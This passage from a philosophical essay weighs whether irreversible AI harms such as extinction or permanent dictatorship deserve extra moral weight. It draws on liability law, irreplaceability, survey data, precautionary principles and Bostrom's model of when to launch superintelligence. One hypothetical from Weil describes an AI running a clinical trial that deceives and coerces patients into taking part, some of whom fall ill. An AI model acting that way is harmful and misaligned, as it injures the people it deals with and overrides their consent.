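Yost's principle applies to institutions that punish. Courts claim the authority to coerce people, and they must correct their errors partly because that authority depends on it. An AI developer imposes a risk, as drivers and chemical plants do, without claiming such authority or intending to harm anyone. So even if a court must never execute anyone, it doesn't follow that a developer must never gamble with irreversible harm.

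Extending the principle to everyone would also rule out too much. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a hypothetical case in which police go to a shopping mall to stop a gunman and, through an understandable mistake, kill the wrong person, which they can't remedy. If the possibility of remedy were always required, police could never use lethal force, and by the same reasoning nobody could drive.

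The principle applies more plausibly to governments. A state that permits dangerous AI development would use force against anyone who tried to stop a company's work by breaking into its data centres. The state's coercion is therefore partly why people who bear the risk can't refuse it, and the state arguably owes them a remedy if it has judged wrongly.

Davis's weaker principle also applies to developers, since it depends only on their being fallible. Other things being equal, they should choose the option that leaves their mistakes easier to correct. But the principle doesn't specify how much benefit they should give up to do so.

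### Liability law and uncollectable damages

Liability law normally gives companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this incentive fails for AI because most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could collect damages (*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that an award for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the harm was even larger. After extinction there would be no court, claimant or defendant, so a company that runs a 1% risk of causing extinction expects to pay no damages for that risk.

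Weil proposes to collect the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. He gives an example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. An AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The system has revealed a dangerous flaw in a case that a court can still deal with. The court would order the company to pay for the patients' injuries and also for the catastrophe it had risked, at a price set by the probability of that catastrophe. Each patient's share of the punitive damages would be

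S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>).

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, estimated as of the time the company acted. C<sub>P</sub> is the patient's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected loss for which people could collect. E<sub>P</sub> measures how far precautions against the patient's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure over all the collectable harms. E<sub>P</sub> is 1 if halving the patient's expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by only 10%.

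Suppose the system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and a court values each life at $10 million. N is then $80 billion, even if the court ignores future generations. A patient who suffered a tenth of the collectable harm, with an average link to the catastrophe, would receive $8 billion. The purpose of this sum is to make the company pay for the risk it took, though it would be absurd as compensation for an illness.

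With a 1% chance of extinction, N would be $800 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil's proposal therefore works best for small risks of extinction, and a company that took a large risk could still leave most of the damages unpaid.

The proposal also works only if a smaller case comes first. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that it would fail if a catastrophe came without such a warning. He admits it would do little to restrain governments, which the law often shields from liability and which respond more to politics than to money. Courts would also have to estimate N, and he suggests they use tests of what a model can do and tends to do.

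Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil accepts this danger in an online discussion and says it is why the formula must give heavy weight to the link between the two. That is the right response in principle, but the strength of the link may be the hardest number to estimate. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that harms suitably linked to catastrophe might be hard to find at all. It proposes that governments act as insurer of last resort, charge developers fees in advance and spend the money on research to reduce the risk. This has the advantage of not depending on a warning, though the paper acknowledges that a government could not pay for extinction either.

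These proposals put a price on the risk but don't give its victims redress. The money goes to patients in a drug trial or to research, not to the people a catastrophe would harm. If only expected harm matters, a well-chosen price would be enough. Paying everyone exposed, as Nozick suggested for risks of death, would come closer to redress. On the figures above, each person would receive $10 for the one-in-a-million risk and $100,000 for the 1% risk, but would still have had no chance to refuse.

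### Whether lost redress is simply more harm

Defenders of the expected-harm view can say that compensation makes victims better off, so losing it is one more harm to add to the total. That accounts for the money but not for what the wrongdoer owes. Suppose a company's negligence costs Ana and Ben $50,000 each. The company repays Ana but not Ben, who inherits $50,000 from an aunt. Ana and Ben end up equally well off, but the company still owes Ben.

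The wrong may occur when someone takes the risk, which would answer the objection that the company wrongs Ben by refusing to pay, whereas nobody refuses anything after extinction. Someone who borrows money without mentioning that they couldn't repay it if their plans failed treats the lender badly, even if the plans succeed. A developer that risks a harm it could never make good does something similar to everyone it exposes to that risk. Nozick asks whether acting without the means to compensate others for the harm one risks violates their rights, and worries that banning all such acts would leave people with very little freedom. Requiring those means only for very large risks would avoid most of that problem.

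None of this will persuade someone who thinks only consequences matter. Yost concedes this about his own argument, because on that view a state should sometimes hide its mistake instead of compensating for it.

### Redress over centuries

Distant generations may also seem to have no chance of redress to lose. By the year 2600, the people who took the gamble will be long dead and their company will probably have disappeared. Even if the harm were easy to stop, nobody could make them compensate the people harmed.

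But institutions can outlive their members. Governments repay debts taken on before anyone now in office was born, the practice Jefferson complained about, and they can accept responsibility for old injustices in the same way. This might extend the chance of compensation by a century or two. It is hard to believe it would last a thousand years, so the objection seems largely right about money.

It is much less convincing about control. People living under a dictatorship in 2600 could have their freedom restored by whoever could then end it, even if the original wrongdoers had died centuries earlier. A permanent dictatorship removes that chance. But restoring freedom is hard to separate from correction, and losing the chance of correction is already a wrong under the right to an open future. Someone who accepts both arguments therefore risks counting the same loss twice.

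### What redress adds to the two gambles

The units of harm already account for compensation, since they measure what people suffer after any payments they receive. The gambles could still differ in whether victims have claims that nobody can meet, but this difference doesn't always favour the correctable gamble.

Suppose the correctable gamble causes deaths from an epidemic that later people stop, while the permanent gamble causes a slight, lasting fall in soil fertility. A well-run fund could compensate farmers in every generation for most of their losses, but on Yost's view nobody could remedy the deaths. The redress argument then counts against the *correctable* gamble.

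If both harms are dictatorships, the loss of redress counts against the permanent one. When the fifty-year regime falls, its surviving subjects regain control of their lives and can demand compensation. Those who died under it get no redress, but only in the weak sense that a prisoner may die before a court clears him. Under the thousand-year regime, some forty generations have no prospect of release.

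When the permanent harm is extinction, it counts as worse only if Davis is right about surviving interests. Otherwise, the comparison depends on how many people each gamble kills.

The extra weight is probably small in most of these cases, because people asked in advance would usually rather suffer less than suffer more and receive an apology. A government might justify an expected harm of 51 instead of 50 to the subjects of a dictatorship, for whom redress would mean regaining their freedom. It would find the extra harm harder to justify to farmers who would get only an official admission of fault.

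## The loss of what cannot be replaced

Neither the right to an open future nor the claim to redress fits extinction well, because nobody would be left to hold them. A different argument is based on the value of what would be destroyed. If humanity is valuable and irreplaceable, its end might be a grave loss even if nobody were left to have a complaint.

### Permanence and uniqueness

Sunstein separates two things people may mean when they call damage to nature irreversible. One is a loss of flexibility, which option value measures. The other is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive. People who mourn a species of tiger mean that its value differs in kind from that of money or another species, not just that it would take a lot of money to make up for the loss. Sunstein thinks lost flexibility best explains the worry about climate change, while distinctiveness best explains the worry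 about endangered species.

A distinctive thing need not be infinitely valuable. People pay only so much to protect a species, and they take some precautions for their children but not others. Lost flexibility justifies spending more on precautions, by an amount one can try to calculate, but in Sunstein's view distinctiveness implies no particular premium. Recognizing it helps us see what kind of thing we are giving up, but doesn't settle how much we should pay to keep it. Precautions can also destroy distinctive things, as when a dam built to replace coal power floods a valley.

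Permanent losses often involve things that can be replaced, such as a television burned in a house fire, and the loss of something unique, such as a stolen heirloom, may be temporary. Sunstein mentions the loss of a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but hardly matters, and Westeren mentions snowflakes, which are unique but not worth saving. So this argument gives extra weight to a permanent loss only if the thing lost was valuable and nothing else could restore its value.

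### What makes something irreplaceable

Westeren imagines waking to a fire with a few minutes to save some possessions. Most people would take the family cat and a grandmother's necklace before the television and an expensive rug, even though the television and rug would sell for more. He concludes that we have a special reason to save things whose value we can't replace. Such things need not be more valuable than others, and other reasons can outweigh this one. It may be right to save something replaceable but immensely valuable before something irreplaceable that matters only a little.

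It is harder to explain how anything could be irreplaceable. If we value a species because it keeps down insects, another species that eats as many insects could replace it. The same seems true of anything we value for a useful or beautiful feature, since something else could have that feature too. The political philosopher Brian Barry pointed out the unwelcome implication that, if only such features matter, our descendants might be just as well off walking on artificial grass among convincing plastic trees.

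Westeren answers that some things are irreplaceable because nothing else could have their history with the people who value them. If a community has guarded an object for generations, a perfect copy would not be the thing their ancestors kept, and they would know it. Ways of life can be irreplaceable for the same reason. Many species and coastlines, by contrast, are irreplaceable only in practice, because a substitute is possible but might be hard to find. Westeren therefore sees less reason than many environmentalists do to oppose a sea wall that spoils a stretch of coast nobody is attached to.

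This account applies well to a permanent dictatorship that stamps out languages and religions, but less well to extinction, because the value it describes is value to somebody. If everyone died, the community's object would decay in its case, but nobody would be left to whom it mattered. Westeren also thinks that each human being has irreplaceable value in their own right. That makes every death a grave loss, but a disaster with survivors would cause such losses too. To show that extinction is worse because it is final, we need a reason to think that humanity itself is irreplaceable.

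### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. Suppose a town could melt down a fine old bell to cast a slightly finer one. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value should do it. Cohen thinks we can also value the bell as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and not only for how much value it contains. He adds more briefly that we must accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the collection containing this essay notes that the bias isn't absolute, so a much better bell could still justify melting the old one.

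Critics can reply that the preference reflects attachment. People wouldn't swap their friends for better ones, but this may show only that love is partial, not that everyone should adopt that partiality as a principle. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) defends a version of the bias that he calls "object-affecting" and that depends less on anyone's feelings. On this view, roughly, destroying the old bell is bad for that bell, whereas failing to cast the new one isn't bad for anything, because the new bell never exists.

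Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, applies a related idea to our species. He contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. The first is that more happy people would live. The second is that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth caring about for its own sake, and trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. On this view, we have reason to prevent our species from ending, however many people that involves, without having to fill the galaxy with people.

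This explains something that counting deaths leaves out. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them.

Samuel Scheffler describes a "conservative dimension of valuing": if we value something, we normally want it to last (quoted in Torres 2025, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*). Singing, friendship and jokes would all end with us, which is part of why the prospect of extinction is so shocking. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler also claims that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, because the prospect of extinction threatens our ability to care about other things far more than the prospect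 of our own deaths does. This shows that many of us already value humanity's survival, but not that its survival would matter if we stopped valuing it.

Torres denies that any such further loss makes extinction bad. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Once everyone is gone, nobody exists to suffer from humanity's absence. On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, our extinction would not be bad.

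Frick can accept that nobody would suffer and still think something valuable had been lost. Feinberg's description of such an ending as a tragedy that violates no one's rights fits Frick's view well, but it also shows a limit to the argument. If humanity's value gives a developer a reason not to risk extinction, that reason isn't a complaint by future people, so ignoring it wouldn't wrong *them*.

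### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a version of Parfit's comparison to test whether most people see a great difference between a disaster that leaves survivors and one that does not. Their three outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

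Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% dying worst then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad. They ran the experiment with 1,251 people in Britain, then repeated it with 855 Americans and, in a shorter form, with 196 Oxford students.

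| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| People die, but survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

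Participants given the reminder read that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. This roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Describing a future without war or crime, and with much less suffering, raised the share further. All the increases over the first row were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the American sample. Another sample consisted of people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. Of the 28 in that sample who saw the version with no further prompt and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

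Parfit expected most people to disagree with him, and most did when they were not prompted. Schubert and colleagues warn against treating these answers as considered judgments, because people often fail to think about the long term unless reminded. In both public samples, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

Many people may also give extinction special weight even if the share in the first row is low. Suppose the death of each 1% of the population counts as 1 unit of badness. The first difference is then 80, and the second is 20 plus whatever else is bad about humanity ending. Someone who thought this further loss was as bad as the deaths of half the population would put the second difference at 70 and still choose the first. Only people who think the further loss is worse than the deaths of 60% of the population would choose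 the second.

High shares also do not show that irreversibility has extra weight. The long-term prompts drew attention to how much future would be lost, and respondents may have counted that loss as part of the harm. To test for extra weight, an experiment would have to compare a permanent and a temporary loss of the same total size. The zebra result is more suggestive, since respondents may have cared about the survival of the species as well as individual animals. But the researchers explain it differently, as a sign that respondents cared less about dead zebras than about dead people.

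Later studies in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% to 70% of participants in three surveys, two in the United States and one in China, thought extinction within a century would be bad. The studies did not repeat the comparison between partial and total loss, but the reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, which is close to what Scheffler describes. Other strongly endorsed reasons were the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. Yet when Americans ranked eight issues by importance, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

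These surveys are useful evidence against anyone who says that ordinary moral thinking plainly treats extinction as a special case, or plainly doesn't. They can't establish whether extinction is a special case, because majority opinion can be wrong, as it was when most people in many past societies accepted slavery. The answers also change a great deal when the question changes.

### Whether uniqueness is just one more value

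A defender of the expected-harm view can say that being irreplaceable makes a thing more valuable, so we should count its loss as a greater harm and then compare totals as usual. This works in many cases, such as a painting that is worth more because no other painting is like it.

It doesn't fully capture Cohen's bias. Suppose the old bell is worth 100 and a new one would be worth 105. If neither existed yet, the town should cast the better bell. But if the old bell already exists, Cohen would keep it. No fixed pair of values gives both answers, because the right choice depends on which bell already exists.

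One could add a penalty of, say, 6 for destroying an existing valuable thing, which would make the totals favour keeping the bell. That is a reasonable way to make decisions, but the penalty is an extra weight, because it isn't part of either bell's value. It applies only to destruction, not to every permanent harm. It would count against bombing a cathedral in a war that lasted a week, but not against a lasting fall in income.

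Westeren also argues that if someone loses a cat and receives enough money to be just as happy as before, they may still have reason to regret the loss. This seems right, but a reason for regret doesn't determine what someone should choose. He accepts that people can have reason to regret a loss even when allowing it was the best choice.

### Whether successors could replace us

Perhaps other beings could carry on everything that matters about humanity. Torres points out that some writers already define humanity in a way that allows for this. Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Greaves and MacAskill count as human any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On such definitions, an AI system could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction, if it or its successors counted as human.

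If AI successors were as numerous as us and lived equally good lives, someone who cares only about total value would see no loss beyond the killing and any suffering that came with it. Cohen's bias implies that such successors would not make up for losing us, just as an equally good bell doesn't make up for melting the old one. But a bias worth 6 can't justify keeping a bell worth 100 instead of one worth 200, and successors far better than us could outweigh it too. The claims of the people the successors would kill are a stronger objection to that kind of replacement.

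Whether successors would continue humanity depends largely on how they came about. Human traditions have always changed as people passed them on, and descendants who inherited our languages, jokes and unfinished work might continue humanity even with very different bodies. An AI civilisation that wiped us out and later invented equally good music would be more like the perfect copy of the community's object. *‘Humanity’* points out that Frick raises the question of what humanity's survival means without giving a positive answer, and anyone who wants to use his argument against AI successors needs one.

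The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably come to favour ending it. If he is right, an impartial observer might not mind our replacement, but that wouldn't entitle a developer to risk it. Westeren thinks policymakers can ignore his own attachment to a houseplant from a friend but not the attachments of whole communities, and attachment to humanity's future is shared far more widely than those.

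### When the permanent gamble destroys more

If the permanent gamble would cause a slight, lasting fall in soil fertility and the correctable gamble would cause an epidemic, this argument gives no reason to think the permanent gamble worse. If the epidemic killed the last speakers of a language before anyone stopped it, the correctable gamble would be the worse one, because later people could end the epidemic but could not restore what it had already destroyed.

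A permanent dictatorship that suppresses minority cultures is probably worse than a temporary one that does the same. After fifty years, old people may still remember the songs and rituals and teach them to their grandchildren. After a thousand years, scholars might reconstruct some of them from records, but no one would be left who had learned them from earlier generations.

The argument is most useful when the permanent harm is extinction, because the right to an open future adds nothing there. Suppose the 5,000 units already include all the deaths and all the future wellbeing lost. If the end of humanity is a further loss equivalent to 1,000 units, the government could again accept a correctable gamble with an expected harm of up to 60. Sunstein's account of distinctive goods, Cohen's bias and Frick's idea of final value don't specify the size of this further loss, and on Torres's view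 it is zero.

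## Extra precaution against irreversible harm, and the irreversible costs of waiting

Defenders of precautionary principles hope to guide decisions about extinction without putting a figure on the loss of humanity. The best-known principle is in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", countries may not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. The declaration lists irreversible damage separately from serious damage, so permanence seems to be a reason for concern in itself. But it only rules out one excuse for doing nothing, and sets no limit on what countries should give up to prevent such damage.

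### Three precautionary principles

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, the principle is that they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For example, they might cut greenhouse gas emissions a little now so that they can limit warming more cheaply if it proves worse than expected. A full calculation of expected harm already includes the value of that option, so this principle gives permanence no extra weight.

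The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a different principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). It starts from the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, it picks the first, giving up a chance of 15 to avoid ending up 1 worse off. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists them:

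- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Irreversibility is not among these conditions. A harm may be unacceptable partly because it is permanent, but a brief massacre is unacceptable too. Gardiner's principle is therefore a guide to choice under ignorance, and it gives no extra weight to permanence. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that the principle even matches our intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a collection of practices from navigation matches them better.

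The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas went much further in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought that any large undertaking risks some of what belongs to other people, because our lives are bound up with theirs. But he held that nobody may risk everything others have to improve things. A leader may risk everything to save a nation from destruction or enslavement, but not to make it richer or greater. And nobody may ever risk the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. Because the rule also protects humanity's essence, people could break it without killing anyone, by risking a future in which human beings survived but could no longer act as free and responsible agents.

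Jonas based the rule on a duty to ensure that humanity continues, and we don't owe this duty to the people who would otherwise never be born. The rule therefore covers extinction, unlike the right to an open future. It also does more than give permanence extra weight, because it forbids weighing the end of humanity against ordinary gains. His "heuristic of fear", the advice to take gloomy forecasts more seriously than hopeful ones, is a separate idea about how to handle poor evidence.

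| Principle | When it applies | What it requires | Does permanence have extra weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle | An irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood | Pay to stay able to prevent it | No |
| Core precautionary principle | Unknown probabilities, an unacceptable worst case and little to gain | Choose the option with the least bad worst outcome | No |
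| Jonas's rule | A gamble with everything others have, or with humanity itself | Don't gamble for the sake of improvement | Yes, for harms this grave |

The government knows that the chance of harm is 1% in both the correctable and the permanent gamble, so neither Sunstein's principle nor Gardiner's distinguishes between them. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates a dislike of unknown probabilities from the view that we should give more weight to worse scenarios even when we know their probabilities, and favours the second as a basis for precaution. That view doesn't distinguish between the gambles either, because the worst outcome of each is a loss of 5,000 units, and someone who doubled the weight of that loss would have to double it for both. Only Jonas's rule forbids the permanent gamble and not the correctable one, and only if the permanent harm is something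 like extinction or a regime that destroys human freedom, rather than a lasting fall in soil fertility.

### Irreversible losses on every side

The main objection to all such principles is that precautions cause losses too, and some of those losses are permanent. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) considers a strong principle on which any activity that might endanger people or nature calls for regulation, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that it forbids every course of action, including inaction. Requiring years of drug tests protects some patients from harmful drugs, but others die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. The expense of regulation may also kill people, since poverty is bad for health. Sunstein cites, without endorsing, estimates of one death for every $7 million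 to $50 million that regulation costs.

He also suggests that people overlook these losses because they mind losing what they have much more than missing an equal gain. They therefore notice the deaths a new technology causes more than the deaths it would have prevented. What the strong principle recommends then seems clear only because the people using it overlook some of the dangers.

Sunstein accepts weak precautionary principles like the one in the Rio Declaration. He warns that under his own principle, too, regulators who pay to prevent one irreversible harm may cause another. This doesn't make the principle useless, but regulators have to compare the two harms.

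When both options are dangerous, it may not be clear which one is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding a chemical might save it, but the lake might also recover by itself or die anyway. If the lake's death has a value of −12 and the chemical's side effects −5, the worst outcome is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. But people who do nothing might regret losing a lake they could have saved, which would leave them 7 worse off than if they had added the chemical. If they add it unnecessarily, they are only 5 worse off than if they had done nothing. Adding the chemical therefore minimises the greatest possible regret.

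### Kolstad's opposing irreversibilities

In 1996 the economist Charles Kolstad modelled a climate policy that could cause irreversible losses by cutting emissions too little or too much. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so a government that cuts too little can't quickly reduce the amount already there. A government that cuts too much can't recover the money it spent on equipment. If people will later learn how harmful warming is, the first problem is a reason to cut more now and the second is a reason to cut less. Which reason is stronger depends on how quickly the gas decays, how quickly the equipment wears out and how much people will learn.

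The irreversibility of emissions also matters less than one might expect, because a country can often make up for excess emissions by emitting less later. If it emits 10 units too much this decade and had planned to emit 50 in the next, it can emit 40 instead and reach the total it would have chosen with better information. This correction is impossible only if it would require negative emissions. In Kolstad's numerical work on greenhouse gases, the sunk investment tended to have the larger effect, so the prospect of learning was a reason for somewhat weaker controls at first.

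That result doesn't mean governments should do little about climate change. Sunstein concludes that the irreversible losses from warming justify the irreversible costs of preventing it. The result also doesn't apply to every kind of damage, because it depends on people being able to make up for an early mistake by doing more later. They couldn't do that after extinction. After an unnecessary delay, they could still adopt the technology, but they couldn't bring back the people who had died waiting for it.

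### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that shared our goals might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026) bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on these deaths. Unlike in his earlier work on existential risk, he leaves out future generations and asks when superintelligence would be best for people now alive. He rejects the common comparison between developing it and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares the choice to that of a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation.

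In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average if nobody builds superintelligence. If somebody does and it goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Launching it then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence would only increase the average from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

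Bostrom then allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate, r, while people die at the rate m<sub>0</sub> before the launch and m<sub>1</sub> after a successful one. Rearranging his solution shows that people should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r).

With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, this gives the following waiting times.

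| Initial risk of killing everyone | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| Highest acceptable risk at launch | 69% | 19% | 3% |

If safety research is very slow, people gain little by waiting, and if it is very fast, they don't need to wait long.

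Other assumptions change these times. People wait longer if they care less about distant years or dislike gambling with their lives. They usually wait less if life after superintelligence would also be much better, or if they give priority to the old and sick, who have the least time. In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once a system with the necessary abilities exists, because researchers can test the system itself. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

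The assumed death rate seems too high for judging short delays. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average remaining life of 40 years, but it implies that 2.5% of people die every year. On Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the current rate is about 0.8%, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. If we put 0.8% into the formula and the risk falls by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk reaches about 6%, not 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, this means waiting roughly ten years instead of eight months, even allowing for the death rate to rise as people age. So a much longer wait than the one in the table may be best for people now alive, even before we consider anyone else.

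### What the model leaves out

The model also gives no special weight to extinction. Bostrom notes that we can interpret the risk as the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill half of humanity would then count the same as one with a 50% chance of killing everyone, since average life expectancy is 700 years in both cases. The model therefore doesn't capture Parfit's contrast between a war that leaves survivors and a war that leaves none.

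Bostrom acknowledges that the model is partial, saying in a note at the start of the LessWrong version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he set aside an analysis based on existential risk. A reply to a critic there, apparently also his, says that he wouldn't endorse this stance all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. One of his concerns is his own chance of reaching 65, so the dispute isn't only between people alive today and future generations. People who care only about those now alive can still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

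If we count future people, a delay can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk of extinction only very slightly, because so many lives are at stake. If each person who dies during a delay loses 1,400 years of life, or about 20 ordinary lifetimes, a one-year delay loses 1.2 billion lifetimes. Bostrom earlier estimated that at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives are still to come. On these figures, a year's delay is worth it if it reduces the chance of extinction by just one in eight million.

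### A pause can end, but extinction can't

Someone who favours a pause can reply that people can lift a pause if it turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can undo a launch that turns out to be fatal.

People can reverse a decision to pause, but they can't bring back those who died during it. At the present rate, about 600 million people would die during a ten-year pause. The loss could be enormous even though superintelligence probably wouldn't have saved all of them. Cures take time to develop and distribute, and medical research with weaker AI could continue during a pause.

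We can test the reply by making the number of expected deaths equal. Suppose a pause of about 15 months would certainly cause 80 million deaths, but would remove a 1% chance that superintelligence kills all eight billion people alive. Expected deaths among people now alive are 80 million either way. If the pause is still the better choice, the reason can't be that the people who die because of it could recover their losses.

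Unlike extinction, a pause leaves survivors who can still build superintelligence later, learn from what went wrong and have children. Expected harm already includes most of this difference. Any extra weight on avoiding extinction has to come from the idea that humanity is irreplaceable, or from Jonas's duty to keep it in existence. The contrast between a pause and extinction helps us see why those arguments matter, but it isn't a further argument for extra weight.

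If the danger is permanent dictatorship instead, the right to an open future also supports a pause, because people could later end an unnecessary pause but could not end the dictatorship.

### Pauses that become permanent

People can correct a mistaken pause only if they remain able to lift it. Bostrom describes how a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. People may decide "not today" when the launch date arrives, and again at each new date. Or the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, and so have good reason to wait a few more decades. Competition would probably prevent endless postponement, unless one country or international body controlled all development.

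The type of pause therefore matters. If the leading developer delays its own launch, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, which may be too soon to make anyone safer. An internationally enforced ban could last much longer, because development couldn't continue anywhere else, and the powers needed to enforce it might outlast the reason for having them.

A ban that free people renew every ten years remains reversible, even if it lasts for centuries. But if a surveillance state that nobody can remove enforces the ban, it is a form of lock-in, and it could wrong later people in the same way as a permanent dictatorship that began with AI.

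How much this should worry us depends on what life under a permanent ban would be like. Suppose a good future with superintelligence is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing. Launching now has a 10% risk of extinction, so it is worth 90. A pause would lower the risk to 4% at a loss of 1, but there is a chance s that it becomes a permanent ban worth b. The value of pausing is

(1 − s) × 96 + s × b − 1.

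If people would live almost as well without superintelligence, so that b is 90, pausing is better unless s is above 83%. If a permanent ban would bring poverty and oppression, so that b is only 20, pausing is worse if s is above about 7%. Two people who agree about the risk of extinction and the chance that a pause becomes permanent can therefore still disagree about pausing, because they disagree about how well humanity could do without superintelligence.

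### Lost benefits and lost futures

A death during a pause is as permanent as a death in a catastrophe, even if the pause only withholds a benefit while the catastrophe takes away something people already have. A woman of 80 who dies during a pause and a woman of 30 killed by an AI system both lose the rest of their lives, and neither loss can be undone.

But the two women don't have the same complaint. The younger woman could have demanded that nobody kill her. The older woman may have a claim to medical care, but it is hard to believe that this includes a treatment that might kill everyone else. The comparison with surgery is weak for a similar reason, since a heart patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, while a developer who launches superintelligence risks the lives of eight billion people, including children and those who have refused. Supporters of a launch can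 answer that a government enforcing a pause does more than withhold a benefit, because it stops willing people from developing a cure. That gives the older woman some complaint against the government, though a weaker one than that of someone whom a developer kills.

The two losses also differ for humanity as a whole. If a cure for ageing arrives in 2050 instead of 2040, some people die before they can receive it, but later people still benefit. Extinction leaves nobody to benefit. A temporary pause is therefore irreversible for the people who die during it, but humanity can still correct it. A permanent ban would be irreversible for both.

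### Whether the principles still decide

Gardiner's principle doesn't clearly apply to superintelligence. Its second condition requires that people care little about what they might gain, but someone who is dying may care a great deal about another thousand years of life. A defender could say that no gain can compensate for extinction, but that would bring the principle close to Jonas's rule.

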